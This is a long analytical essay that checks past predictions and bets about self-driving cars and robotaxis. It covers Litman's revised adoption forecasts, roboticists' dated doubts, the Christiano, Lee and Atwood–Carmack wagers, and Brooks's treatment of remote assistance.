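Litman concludes that a new car technology normally takes several decades to go from first sale to saturation, and that driverless cars will probably take longer because they are more complex and cost more. He objects to the comparison optimists often make with smartphones and digital cameras, which spread much faster, because camera failures are seldom fatal and cars last much longer than phones. He adds that most of the optimists have money in the industry.

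Litman's comparison also has a weakness, because a technology can reach people without their buying new cars. Navigation, which is on his own list, took more than 30 years to spread as equipment fitted to cars. But Litman also notes that drivers can now get Google Maps and Waze free on their phones, so someone with a 20-year-old car can have up-to-date directions.

In *Ready or waiting?*, a magazine summary of his 2013 report, Litman (2014) estimated that even a mature self-driving system would add $5,000 to $20,000 to the price of a car, or $1,000 to $3,000 a year once maintenance and services were included. He calculated that a typical owner would save about $500 a year if the car used 10 percent less fuel and cost 30 percent less to insure. Most people would therefore be paying for convenience, and he expected the first buyers to be wealthy people who can't drive or who drive very long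 distances.

Litman then works out how driverless cars would spread among all cars in use. Even after half of new cars are driverless, most cars on the road will still be older ones that need a driver.

### What changed between editions

Litman's 2014 summary is the earliest version compared here. Its "level 4" means a car that can make a whole trip with nobody capable of driving on board. That was the top level of an older government scale and corresponds roughly to Level 5 on the SAE scale. The middle column is from *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, February 2020), which uses the SAE levels. The percentages are shares of new-car sales, of cars in use and of miles traveled, in that order.

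| | January 2014 | 6 February 2020 | 19 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | About 2020, as an assumption | 2030s | Late 2020s |
| Added price | Tens of thousands of dollars at first, later $5,000–20,000 | Several thousand dollars | Thousands of dollars |
| 2030s | Shown only on a chart | 2–5%, 1–2%, 1–4% | Same |
| 2040s | About 50%, 30%, 40% | 20–40%, 10–20%, 10–30% | Same |
| 2050s | Most cars in use | 40–60%, 20–40%, 30–50% | Same |
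| 2060s | Shown only on a chart | 80–100%, 40–60%, 50–80% | Same |
| Half of new cars | 2040s | 2050s | 2045 |
| Half of cars in use | 2050s | 2060s | 2060 |

Between 2014 and February 2020, Litman pushed back all his predicted dates for driverless cars, the first sale by at least ten years and the other milestones by about a decade. The change was reasonable, since 2020 had arrived and nobody was selling such a car. He had offered 2020 as the date of the first sale only "for argument's sake" and had warned that the technology might not be for sale until the 2030s or 2040s.

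Litman then moved some of the dates back within four months. In the 5 June 2020 edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2020), he predicted that the first sale would be possible by the late 2020s and that half of new sales would be driverless by 2045. The abstract gave the late 2020s, but the forecast chapter still assumed the 2030s. The two agreed by April 2026.

The table of percentages, however, did not change. It still puts driverless cars at 20 to 40 percent of sales in the 2040s and at half only in the 2050s, while the surrounding text gives 2045 for half. Litman's wording doesn't make clear which date he means, because he calls 2045 probable in one place, writes "at least" 2045 in another, and says in a third that "as much as half" of sales could be driverless by then.

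Litman does not draw attention to these revisions. The contents page of the April 2026 edition lists no record of changes, and he does not mention in the summary or the forecasting chapter that he used to give other dates. In that chapter, he does recount how Chris Urmson, a leading developer of driverless cars, predicted in 2015 that his son would never need a license and by 2019 had settled for a much more modest forecast. Brooks gives his readers a yearly scorecard, but anyone who wants to follow Litman's changes of mind has to find the old editions and compare them line by line.

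Litman also leaves old sentences in place. In April 2026 he still wrote that, "optimistically," autonomous vehicles "will be safe and reliable by 2025," exactly as he had in June 2020. He also still put electric cars at about 1 percent of sales, in the same words as in 2020. So when a number in his report is unchanged, he may have reconsidered it and kept it, or he may not have looked at it again.

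Litman's first date could now prove too early, because it requires a car that drives itself everywhere to appear by the end of 2029, and no company is close to selling one. He allows for this, writing that reliable Level 5 driving might take five years or another 25, and may be infeasible for decades.

### How long would half the fleet take?

Suppose every new car is driverless from some year on, and owners replace about 7 percent of the fleet each year. How long would it take for half of all cars to be driverless?

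The answer depends on which cars people scrap. If they always scrap the older, human-driven ones, the driverless share grows by 7 percentage points a year and reaches half in 50 ÷ 7 years, or a little over seven. If scrapping is random, some of the scrapped cars are driverless, so the human-driven share shrinks to 93 percent of its previous size each year and reaches half when 0.93ⁿ = 0.5, or after about 9.6 years. Both estimates assume a constant number of cars. Owners mostly scrap old cars but sometimes wreck new ones, so the true figure should lie in between.

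Litman's own figures give a similar but slightly slower result. He writes that about half the cars in use are more than ten years old. If that stays true, driverless cars would make up half the fleet after about ten years of being the only cars sold.

Driverless cars would account for most miles driven well before then. New cars travel about 15,000 miles in their first year, but only about 10,000 in their tenth and 5,000 in their fifteenth. Litman therefore attributes 80 percent of all miles to the newer half of the fleet. By these figures, driverless cars would account for half of all miles after roughly six years.

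Litman's mileage figures undercut one of his own arguments. He writes that for most travel to be driverless by 2045, almost every car built after 2035 would have to be driverless, and people would have to buy new cars much faster than they do now. In February 2020 he said they would have to buy them three times as fast. But by his mileage figures, if every new car were driverless from 2035, about 80 percent of travel would be driverless by 2045 even if people kept buying cars at the ordinary rate.

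Litman's dates are so late mainly because he judges that driverless cars will stay expensive and that buyers will be slow to want them. In his table, the cars need more than 30 years to go from the first sale to nearly all new sales, and replacing the existing fleet adds only about ten years to that. These two assumptions most deserve scrutiny, but there is little evidence about either yet because nobody can buy a driverless car.

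### Taxis

Shladover predicted when a car would be able to drive itself anywhere, and Litman's percentages describe how such cars replace privately owned ones. Neither forecast was meant to predict shared robotaxis. A robotaxi company can operate without most of the replacement Litman describes, because it needs a few thousand cars and a mapped zone, and its passengers can keep their own cars.

Litman's table puts driverless cars at 0 percent of sales, the fleet and travel in the 2020s. The table is right so far, because Waymo's few thousand cars are far too few to change any of those figures. But it doesn't predict when people would be able to ride to work in a driverless taxi, as they now can in Phoenix.

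Shladover did not mention taxis in his 2016 article. The closest thing to one was his slow shuttle, which would run only where fast traffic could not go. Litman has discussed taxis from early on, mainly to argue that they would not replace private cars. In an early edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, which TrafficInfraTech reprinted without a date, he estimated that a driverless taxi would be cheaper than owning a car only for people who drive less than about 2,500 to 6,000 miles a year. The typical American motorist drives about 10,000. Litman added that many people like to keep tools or child seats in their cars, and that some are proud of their vehicles.

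Litman was less clear about when self-driving taxis would arrive. In the 2018 edition of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, as quoted by a contributor to a Dutch investors' forum, he wrote that they might become available during the 2020s and 2030s. They became available in 2020. In the same passage, he expected the driverless cars of the 2020s to be "expensive novelties" that could not operate in mixed urban traffic. He was describing cars that people would buy, but he was wrong about the traffic, since driverless taxis use the same streets.

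In February 2020 Litman expected trucks and buses to be automated first, particularly for long highway trips. By April 2026 he had added local taxis to the vehicles "likely to automate first," more than five years after Waymo had automated its taxis. He still wrote that companies were "testing" Level 4 vehicles and that driverless taxis might become widely available by the 2030s. His expectation that autonomous trucks may become common in the 2030s and 2040s is not far from the industry's. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) projects that up to 30 percent of new trucks sold in the United States could be autonomous by 2035.

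Journalists have sometimes made Litman sound more pessimistic than he was. In January 2015 he told a transportation conference that he had in mind a car that could take a ten-year-old to Grandma's house alone. Mobility Lab's *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015) reported his view that such cars would not saturate the market and become affordable to middle-income families until about 2060 or later. The headline gave 2060 as the year the cars would be "ready," although a year earlier Litman had assumed the first ones might go on sale around 2020.

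Litman has so far been more accurate than his main opponents about how much driverless taxis would change travel. He quotes a 2017 forecast by Kok and colleagues that fleets of fully driverless vehicles would provide 95 percent of the miles Americans travel within ten years of regulatory approval, which they expected to mean by 2030. Litman replied that people in suburbs and rural areas would not give up their cars for a taxi that might take 10 to 20 minutes to arrive. Just over three years before 2030, most American metropolitan areas have no driverless taxis.

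## AI critics and other roboticists who put dates on their doubts

Unlike Litman and Shladover, other skeptics based their doubts mainly on how artificial intelligence works. They expected software trained on examples of driving to keep failing in situations unlike those examples. They often made this argument but seldom named a year, so only a handful of their statements can be checked against what happened.

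### John Leonard on Manhattan and Boston

John Leonard, a roboticist at MIT, told a seminar in September 2013, "I don't expect to have truly driverless taxis in Manhattan in my lifetime," according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *John Leonard* (2013). He had worked on MIT's entry in the 2006–07 driverless-car contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team's Land Rover finished fourth, and he later thought its design had been too complex.

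Leonard expected practical problems to keep driverless cars out of the mainstream for decades. A driverless car has to work out its position on a map made earlier, and he thought neither the maps nor the positioning was good enough for long, complicated trips. Construction detours and bad weather called for human judgment, and the sensors were very expensive.

Leonard's Manhattan forecast has not been proven wrong, since Waymo does not serve New York. It could be disproven at any time but can't be confirmed while he is alive. His reasons now look weaker, because Waymo's taxis work in San Francisco, which has most of the difficulties he listed except hard winters.

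Leonard later headed research on autonomous vehicles at the Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's robotics and AI laboratory. CarAdvice's *Autonomous cars may not come ‘in my lifetime’* repeats what he told Bloomberg in that role, that a driverless trip from Cambridge to Boston's airport, in any weather or traffic, "might not be in my lifetime." That trip is harder than a taxi ride on a dry day in Manhattan. Because he said "might," he would not have been wrong even if the trip had become possible the following year.

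In July 2020 Leonard co-wrote an MIT policy brief with a clearer time limit. ITS Digest's *Widespread Autonomous Driving a Decade Away or More* (2020) gives the brief's main estimate as at least ten years before cars without a safety driver spread over large areas, even where the weather and roads were good. Snowy and rural places would take longer. In Brooks's terms, this is NET (no earlier than) July 2030. Whether the prediction has already failed depends on what counts as a large area. Waymo's 210-square-mile zone in Los Angeles might qualify, but its 50 square miles of Houston probably would not. Leonard and his co-authors also expected the cars to spread region by region, which is how Waymo has expanded.

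### Gill Pratt's forecast for Level 4

At the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2017, Gill Pratt, who ran the Toyota Research Institute, said that nobody in the car or computer industry was close to Level 5. He said it would take "many years," which is too vague to score.

The transcript, Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), also contains a dated forecast. Pratt thought it likely that "a number of manufacturers" would have Level 4 vehicles operating in specific locations within a decade, or by January 2027. His forecast came true years early. Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, and Zoox and Tesla have followed. He also thought ride services might be the quickest way to bring Level 4 to market. Seven months earlier, Shladover had expected private cars on freeways to be the main use.

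Pratt explained his caution about Level 5 to Ackerman in *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*. He said people can drive most miles while daydreaming, but some miles are "really, really hard," and what matters is how often those occur. Level 4 ranges from a car alone in its own lane to one that can handle Rome's worst traffic in the rain. A company can therefore start with Level 4 where hard miles are rare, but a Level 5 car has to handle all of them.

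Pratt added that Level 4 cars would take decades to become a significant share of those on American roads. That forecast is still unresolved, and Litman would agree with it. The International Institute for Analytics' *Getting real about autonomous cars* reports that, on a panel later in 2017, Pratt declined to make a specific prediction and Leonard called the cars over-hyped. The agreement among these roboticists is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leonard worked at Pratt's institute and Brooks sat on its advisory board, so they had probably heard one another's arguments.

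### Gary Marcus's yearly predictions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, publishes predictions for the coming year and grades his old ones himself. At the start of 2025, in *Review of past predictions*, he predicted with high confidence that people would still use truly driverless cars only in "a modest number of cities, mainly in the West, mainly in good weather."

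He was right. At the end of 2025 Waymo served five metropolitan areas, three of them in the western states. But he had taken little risk, because Waymo already served three areas when he wrote and he predicted only that little would change in twelve months. He gave no number for "modest," and if "the West" meant Western countries, a judge would have to count China's robotaxis too.

A year later, Marcus reported in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions had come true. He didn't say which one had failed, so readers can't tell how he scored his prediction about cars. His new list had nothing about driverless cars, and Waymo tripled the number of metropolitan areas it served that year.

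Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a set of questions on a play-money prediction market, attributes to Marcus the longer-range forecast that driverless taxi rides will be common in 2029 but available in fewer than half of the world's cities of over 100,000 people. There are thousands of such cities, so driverless taxis are very unlikely to reach half of them by then. The prediction that rides will be common is riskier, and it is a forecast of success. The person who set up the questions called Marcus's scoring of his own 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable."

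In 2021 Sridhar Lakshmanan, an engineer at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, guessed that it would take 10 to 15 years before anyone could buy a car that works like a chauffeur. The university published this under a headline that put the first driverless car "decades, not years" away, which is later than he had said.

| Forecast | Falls due | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leonard, 2013: no truly driverless taxis in Manhattan | End of his lifetime | Open |
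| Leonard, later: no Cambridge-to-airport trip in all conditions | End of his lifetime, "might" | Too vague |
| Leonard and co-authors, 2020: not over large areas for at least ten years | July 2030 | Open |
| Pratt, 2017: several makers running Level 4 cars in specific places | January 2027 | Right |
| Pratt, 2017: decades before Level 4 is a significant share of US cars | 2037 or later | Open |
| Lakshmanan, 2021: chauffeur-like cars on sale in 10 to 15 years | 2031–2036 | Open |
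| Marcus, 2025: driverless cars in a modest number of cities | End of 2025 | Right, at little risk |
| Marcus, for 2029: common, but in under half of major cities | 2029 | Open |

Only two of these forecasts can be judged correct so far. Pratt predicted an arrival, and Marcus predicted one year ahead, so neither forecast shows that these critics could tell years in advance how late the cars would be.

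### Doubts without a date

Missy Cummings is often grouped with the forecasters, although her 2016 testimony to a Senate committee gave no date by which driverless cars would be ready. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who was then an engineering professor at Duke University, told the committee that March that companies were rushing out cars "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment." Her written testimony, *Hands Off* (Cummings, 2016), listed rain, snow, police officers' hand signals and pranksters among the unsolved problems. A $60 laser device could make a car detect objects that weren't there. Google had advertised 2 million miles without an accident, a distance that New York's taxis covered in a day and a half. These criticisms all concerned the cars of 2016.

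Five years later, in McKinsey Global Institute's interview *From fighter pilot to robotics pioneer*, Cummings said that driverless cars safe enough for commercial use were not coming "anytime soon," though there might be "very limited" zones for robotaxis. Waymo's mapped zones could count in her favor, though 15 metropolitan areas may be more than "very limited," and she gave no year or number that would settle the question. The only time limit she set in the interview was for airliners, which she thought would need at least one human captain for her lifetime.

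Raj Rajkumar, a driverless-car researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Wall Street Journal that full automation everywhere might never be possible, or was "at least many years or decades away." No outcome this century would clearly contradict that. The headline of Mind Matters' *Expert* predicts no self-driving cars for a decade, but none of the experts quoted in the article does. In late 2023, Marcus's *I lost my license* cited a tally by Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision scientist, of six driverless-car companies out of business and three struggling. The tally was a useful record, but not a forecast.

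In 2019, after Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis for the following year, the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote that he would eat them if they were on the road in 2020, and Brooks offered to help. Lee was enthusiastic about AI, but his prediction was right, and it was more exact and easier to check than anything Cummings or Rajkumar said.

### The argument from unfamiliar situations

The critics' reasons have more in common than their dates. Put together from their various statements, their argument runs as follows:

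1. Software trained on examples is unreliable in situations unlike those examples.
2. Streets produce such situations without end.
3. People handle them through a general understanding of the world.
4. So driverless cars must wait until software has that understanding.

Few engineers would dispute that a system can fail when the data it meets differs from the data it learned from. Marcus says he has been warning about this mismatch, called "distribution shift," since 1998. Software that has learned from thousands of upright cyclists might not recognize one lying in the road under a bicycle. Pratt told Ackerman that cars would inevitably see things they had never trained on, and that deep learning, the usual way of teaching software to recognize objects, does not guarantee a correct response. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut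 to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI.

Marcus argued in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* (August 2023) that the more complicated a domain is, the more unanticipated cases it tends to contain. Lakshmanan thought that the number of cases to test was always growing. Pratt estimated that the world's cars travel very roughly 10 trillion miles a year, so a company that has tested for a few million miles has seen almost none of what can happen. Waymo's 270 million miles are less than 0.003 percent of that total. But even if the list of odd situations is endless, any one car may seldom meet them. A taxi company needs to know how often its cars will meet something they can't handle, and the critics rarely estimated this.

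The third premise plausibly describes people. Cummings said cars must be able to "reason under uncertainty," as drivers do. Pratt's example was a four-way stop, where drivers imagine what they would do in the other person's place. He thought machines were particularly bad at this, but he also thought engineers could build statistical models of how other people behave. By 2025 Brooks found that Waymo's cars took their turn at such junctions pretty well, though nobody has shown that the cars understand the other drivers.

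Even if people need general understanding to drive, it doesn't follow that a machine does, since it might manage in another way. One of the Wall Street Journal's panelists said driverless travel would remain limited until there was human-level AI. Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogs about science, doubted that human-level AI was necessary in The NESS's *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021). He thought engineers might work out how drivers handle odd situations and copy the method in more specialized software.

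Novella was cautious about dates. He reported a consensus that fully self-driving cars were at least a decade away, and wrote that autonomous driving was "not yet a reality." He compared progress to a football field whose first section is ten yards long and each later section is twice as long as the one before, so that the last is 5,120 yards. By the time he wrote this, Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix for ten months.

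A car that does not understand a situation can still stop, or use the workarounds that Templeton described to Brooks, but a cautious choice like stopping helps only if it is also safe. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 did so while pulling over, which is usually cautious. Cummings had said in 2021 that cars must at least learn to "fail gracefully," and the crash is stronger evidence for her point than cases of cars getting stuck behind delivery trucks.

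As stated, the conclusion was wrong about robotaxis. Waymo's taxis work without a driver, though nobody has shown that their software has general understanding. The argument was also a poor guide to dates because it included no failure rate or estimate of when software would improve. Pratt accepted its first two premises and still expected Level 4 within a decade, while Leonard, who also worried about unexpected problems, did not expect driverless taxis in Manhattan in his lifetime.

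### Small areas and human help

The critics reply that Waymo has worked around the problem of unfamiliar situations without solving it. In a passage quoted by one of his readers, Marcus wrote that the company ran in "a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly very good weather." Cummings points to the remote staff who help the cars, and says in the Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings* that "the cars are not autonomous."

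Maps explain only part of Waymo's success. They include lanes and signs, but not the surprises the argument is about, such as a child running into the road or a pallet sticking out of a truck. The point about weather was stronger when Waymo drove mainly in Arizona and California. Waymo now serves Houston, Miami and Orlando, which often get the sudden downpours on Cummings's list, but its cars are still mostly untested in snow.

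The reply about human help is harder to assess because the companies haven't published figures on how often their cars need advice. People are supplying much of the understanding that the critics said was missing if a car needs advice every few miles, but very little if it needs advice once in a thousand miles.

In 2017, Pratt doubted that remote drivers would work. He thought a person in a call center would be bad at taking over suddenly, and that the scheme assumed a working internet and no natural disasters. Waymo largely avoids the first problem because its remote staff only advise the cars. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when those staff fell behind, was close to the kind of disruption he described. According to DSHR (2026), Tesla told California's regulators the following February that the outage showed its own service, which still had human drivers in the cars as well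 as remote operators, was more reliable than Waymo's.

Anyone who accepts the critics' reply has to weaken their conclusion to a claim that cars will need maps, boundaries or helpers until software understands more. That could be true even with robotaxis in every large American city. The original conclusion still stands for Level 5, since no such car exists. Marcus argues in *Rethinking “driverless cars”* that transformers, the technology behind chatbots, will not get cars to that level, but he gives no date for that either.

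## Wagers on driverless cars

People who bet on driverless cars have to agree on what counts as one and on a date for settling the bet. Each side could lose money, so each has a reason to object to vague words like "soon" and "widespread." An essay writer has no opponent to raise those objections. Leonard's statement that a driverless trip to Boston's airport "might not be in my lifetime" would have been hard to bet on because it set no fixed date.

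The odds of a bet also give a rough idea of how confident people were, which few of the skeptics' essays do. Someone who bets at even odds that an event will happen presumably thinks it more likely than not, while someone who stakes $100 to win $300 need only think the chance is better than 25 percent.

Bets can also embarrass people who make claims they don't believe. The people who offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet about human-level AI argued in Fortune (2022) that such offers push public figures to stand by what they say. Musk had not replied, but his silence is weak evidence about what he believed, since $500,000 is a trivial sum to him.

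### Ten cities by July 2023

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen such bets. That April he put the chance at 60 percent.

At 60 percent, Christiano could expect to gain only $20 on a $100 bet (0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100). He said later that he wanted to state his position and bet with as many people as possible, not to make money. He was testing the general principle that seven years is a long time and people are too sure that a technology's present limitations will last.

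The people who bet against Christiano knew more about the subject than he did. He had spent 10 to 20 hours on it, compared with thousands on the future of AI. Almost everyone he talked to in technology and academia thought 50 percent was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He came to believe that this consensus reflected a lot of information about obstacles that the experts couldn't easily put into words. He also decided that the gap between a "pretty good" system and one good enough to use is much bigger than it looks from outside.

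His confidence had fallen well before the deadline, to between 50 and 60 percent in mid-2017 and below 50 percent by 2018. He conceded in July 2023, saying he thought Phoenix was the only city that might clearly count and that Waymo was close to qualifying in San Francisco. A reader pointed out that he had left out Cruise, but even with every city where Cruise was operating, planned to open or was thought likely to open, the list came to eight, so there was no need to argue about the wording.

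Christiano's dozen lost bets all depended on the same event, so they amount to one wrong forecast. They also don't show how good the winners' forecasts were. At even odds, someone who thought the chance was 45 percent and someone who thought it was 1 percent would both have bet against Christiano and won the same amount.

Christiano wrote in 2023 that with the same evidence he should have said 30 to 40 percent. He would then have made fewer bets and asked for better odds. At 35 percent, a $100 bet at even odds loses $30 on average. But he thought 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. In his view the technology and regulations were mature enough for companies to start, so the date of the tenth city depended on many things that could have gone either way, such as the pandemic, which had set back ride-hailing.

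A single outcome cannot show whether 10 percent or 35 percent was the better estimate. Waymo was eight or nine cities short in July 2023, which favors the lower figure. But it added cities quickly once the service worked. By the usual count, it doubled its total in under two months to reach its tenth city on 24 February 2026, about two years and seven months after Christiano's deadline. His point about luck is therefore more plausible than it seemed from the 2023 count, though he had an obvious interest in believing it.

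### Christiano's second forecast

When a reader asked Christiano whether he would make the same bet again, at even odds, with a deadline of July 2028, he said yes. His median estimate was that ten of the 50 largest US cities would have self-driving cars that "a member of the public can hail" in two and a half years, at the end of January 2026. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute of posting, and he told readers to judge from this how stable his numbers were.

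Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas, and in all but Orlando the main city is among the 50 largest by population, though Tampa only just makes the list. The four launches of 24 February, one of which was in Orlando, raised the number of these large cities with Waymo service to nine, and Nashville was the tenth.

The date also depends on what "a member of the public can hail" means, because Waymo admitted only selected riders in its newer cities for the first few months.

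| What counts | Tenth of the 50 largest cities | After Christiano's median |
|---|---|---|
| First public riders, with San José counted separately from San Francisco | 24 February 2026 | Over three weeks |
| First public riders, one city per metropolitan area | 7 April 2026 | About two months |
| Open to anyone, one city per metropolitan area | 14 October 2026 | Eight and a half months |

On any of these readings it was a good forecast, and much better than his first. It was also easier to make, because by 2023 he could see a working service in Phoenix. If anyone had taken the bet for July 2028, he would already have won.

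Some of Christiano's original bets were stricter, requiring the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. Coverage was the share of days on which the service could run multiplied by the share of commutes that began and ended inside its service area. A taxi service that could run on 95 percent of days, with half of all commutes inside its area, would cover only 47.5 percent and fall short.

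He thought San Francisco would pass this test almost immediately and that Phoenix did not yet pass it. His median estimate for when ten cities would pass was three and a half years, or the end of January 2027, which now looks too early. Waymo's Houston zone covered only about 25 square miles when it opened, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026). It has since doubled but still leaves out most of the city.

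### From the Strip to downtown Las Vegas

Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* (2018) describes a bet between Stephen Zoepf, who ran Stanford University's Center for Automotive Research, and a more optimistic friend. The friend would win if, by 27 May 2024, a commercially available autonomous car could take Zoepf from a hotel on the Las Vegas Strip to downtown without a human driver intervening. The loser would give $500 to a charity and pay for the trip to Las Vegas.

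Zoepf told the magazine that the industry was 80 to 90 percent of the way to an automated commercial vehicle, but that the last 10 percent was "pretty hard." He and his colleagues were reluctant to make exact predictions, so the bet provides the only date to check.

Neither man seems to have announced the result, but Zoepf should have won. In May 2024 no company was carrying the public around Las Vegas without a driver. Amazon's Zoox began doing so on the Strip in 2025, and Waymo followed in September 2026. The friend might have argued that a ride with a safety driver who never touched the wheel counted, since the terms ruled out only intervention. But that argument would have been weak, because the magazine says Zoepf would win if the driverless car wasn't yet "road-ready."

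Waymo couldn't have made the trip even when it opened in Las Vegas, more than two years after the deadline. According to Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, Waymo's first service area followed the Strip only as far north as Sahara Avenue, short of downtown.

### No Tesla taxis by the end of 2020

Brooks made his most precise forecast about cars in reply to Musk, and the only stake was the meal that Kai-Fu Lee had proposed. In April 2019, Musk told investors that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year with self-driving hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention." Some people took this to mean a million robotaxis. Others could have taken it as a claim about equipment, which might be true even if no Tesla ever drove a passenger by itself.

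In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks replaced the promise with a countable measure, the number of Tesla taxis in service on 31 December 2020, and predicted that it would be zero. A taxi would count only if it had no human safety driver, if members of the public chose the destination and paid, and if it drove on regular streets among ordinary traffic.

Brooks was right, though a single car would have proved him wrong. Tesla did not start a taxi service until June 2025, in Austin, with employees in the cars to supervise. A month later, Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, reported that Elias Martinez, who runs a community project that tracks Tesla's software, thought it was nowhere near safe enough to operate without them. Employees were still in the front seats when Brooks wrote his January 2026 review, so his count of zero remained correct for at least five years.

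Brooks was wise to limit his prediction to Tesla. Waymo's cars around Phoenix passed all three of his tests on the day he had chosen for the count, so a prediction of zero driverless taxis from any company would have been wrong by less than three months. He might have disputed that Waymo's cars counted, because he also wrote that a real taxi would have to go anywhere an ordinary one goes.

### Washington to Philadelphia, asleep

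The journalist Ryan Avent argued in 2010 that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. In *A Bet*, Timothy B. Lee (2010) wagered $500 that he was wrong. Lee would lose if, on her sixteenth birthday, someone with no driver's license could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car had to be generally available to buy or hire, and nobody could help guide it, either on board or "over the air." They also named a judge.

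Lee won the bet on the agreed terms. Avent's daughter had already been born when Lee wrote on 8 November 2010, so her birthday has passed. Waymo serves neither Washington nor Philadelphia, and no company sells or rents out a car that could make the trip.

Lee had given four reasons for expecting to win. The cars of 2010 relied on a person to take over when things got difficult. Products for the public take longer to build than prototypes for engineers, especially when a fault can kill. He expected juries to punish a carmaker more heavily than a careless driver. He also expected timid regulators to delay approval past 2026, even if everything else went well for Avent.

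His first two reasons have held up best. He was wrong about the regulators, at least in Arizona and California, which let Waymo sell driverless rides years before his deadline. He had thought a government such as China's or Singapore's would probably allow the cars first, because Western democracies would handle the public reaction to a few crashes badly.

The route may have saved Lee from losing the bet. A reader named Tom commented that the "DC to Philly" part could decide it in Lee's favor. A passenger without a license can now fall asleep in a Waymo and wake up across Phoenix, and this December Waymo began letting teenagers ride alone in six cities. If the two men had bet on a trip across one American city of Avent's choice, Lee's only defense would have been to cite the words "over the air" and argue that Waymo's remote staff help guide the cars.

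### Level 5 by 2030

*The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (Atwood, 2022) announced a wager on 4 March 2022 between Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game Doom. Carmack bet Atwood that by 1 January 2030 completely autonomous cars (SAE Level 5) would be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities." The loser will give $10,000, which may be adjusted for inflation, to a charity of the winner's choice.

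Atwood wrote that everyone was underestimating how difficult fully autonomous driving is, and that he would be delighted to lose. He defined a major city as any of the ten most populous in the United States. The car must do all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, and the passenger only chooses a destination. In a later exchange with readers, someone who was evidently Atwood added that one of the ten cities would be enough, that people must be able to pay for the service, and that remote human intervention still counts as human intervention.

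The bet requires a Level 5 car "in major cities," which makes little sense unless the phrase refers only to where people can buy or hire the car. But Level 4 can't be enough to win, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, one of the ten cities, when the two men made the bet. Waymo now serves at least six of the ten.

Carmack wins if a car that clearly meets the Level 5 definition is for sale or hire in one of these cities. Atwood wins if the best service on 1 January 2030 still has a mapped boundary and needs help from staff, as Waymo's does today. The bet would be harder to settle if a taxi covered every street in Phoenix, handled any weather the city gets and needed remote advice once a year. Carmack could argue that it does everything a passenger in a major city needs, while Atwood could argue that it falls short of Level 5 because it can't drive to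 Flagstaff in the snow.

Just over three years remain, and no company is close to selling a Level 5 car, so Atwood is the clear favorite. Neither man seems to have said publicly whether the spread of robotaxis has changed his mind. In June 2025, someone posted a ChatGPT summary of the bet in the forum thread *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. According to the summary, Atwood was ahead, but momentum might swing to Carmack if driverless services were spreading to more cities and handling bad weather by 2027. The services have since spread from four metropolitan areas to 15, but Denver's first winter with public riders has barely begun.

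### The choice of deadline

The skeptics won every bet here that has come due, and those due by mid-2024 were not close. Their record is less impressive than it sounds because the same delay decided all of these bets. Hardly any American city had driverless taxis before 2024, so anyone who bet that they would be running by an earlier deadline in several cities, or in a city outside Arizona and California, was likely to lose.

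Later deadlines favor the doubters much less. Christiano offered to bet on ten large cities by July 2028, and anyone who took the other side would have lost more than a year and a half before the deadline. Lee won in 2026 because his bet required a trip between two cities that Waymo doesn't serve, and Atwood is ahead because his requires Level 5. If either had bet against a driverless taxi in one large American city by the same date, he would have needed to argue that a car with remote help isn't driverless to win.

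## Whether robotaxis that call on remote staff count as driverless

When Timothy B. Lee bet against self-driving cars in 2010, he stipulated that nobody could help guide the car "over the air." Brooks's 2018 forecasts had no such condition, but he has since defended two of them by arguing that remote staff help the taxis.

Brooks predicted that the first driverless taxi service in a major US city would arrive no earlier than 2021 (2022 in the original post). He meant a limited service with fixed stops, marked like bus stops, and restrictions on weather and time of day. He also predicted that a driverless service that let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within a restricted area, would arrive no earlier than 2032.

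### What Brooks wrote each year

In January 2019 Brooks had no driverless service to judge, but he said that to count as driverless, a service must have no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely."

A year later Waymo was running some cars without a driver in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, gave several reasons for not counting them. Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the country. Waymo had approved the riders in advance and banned them from talking about anything that went wrong. The cars did not run in the rain. He also wrote that a remote safety driver watched every ride, although one person could watch several cars.

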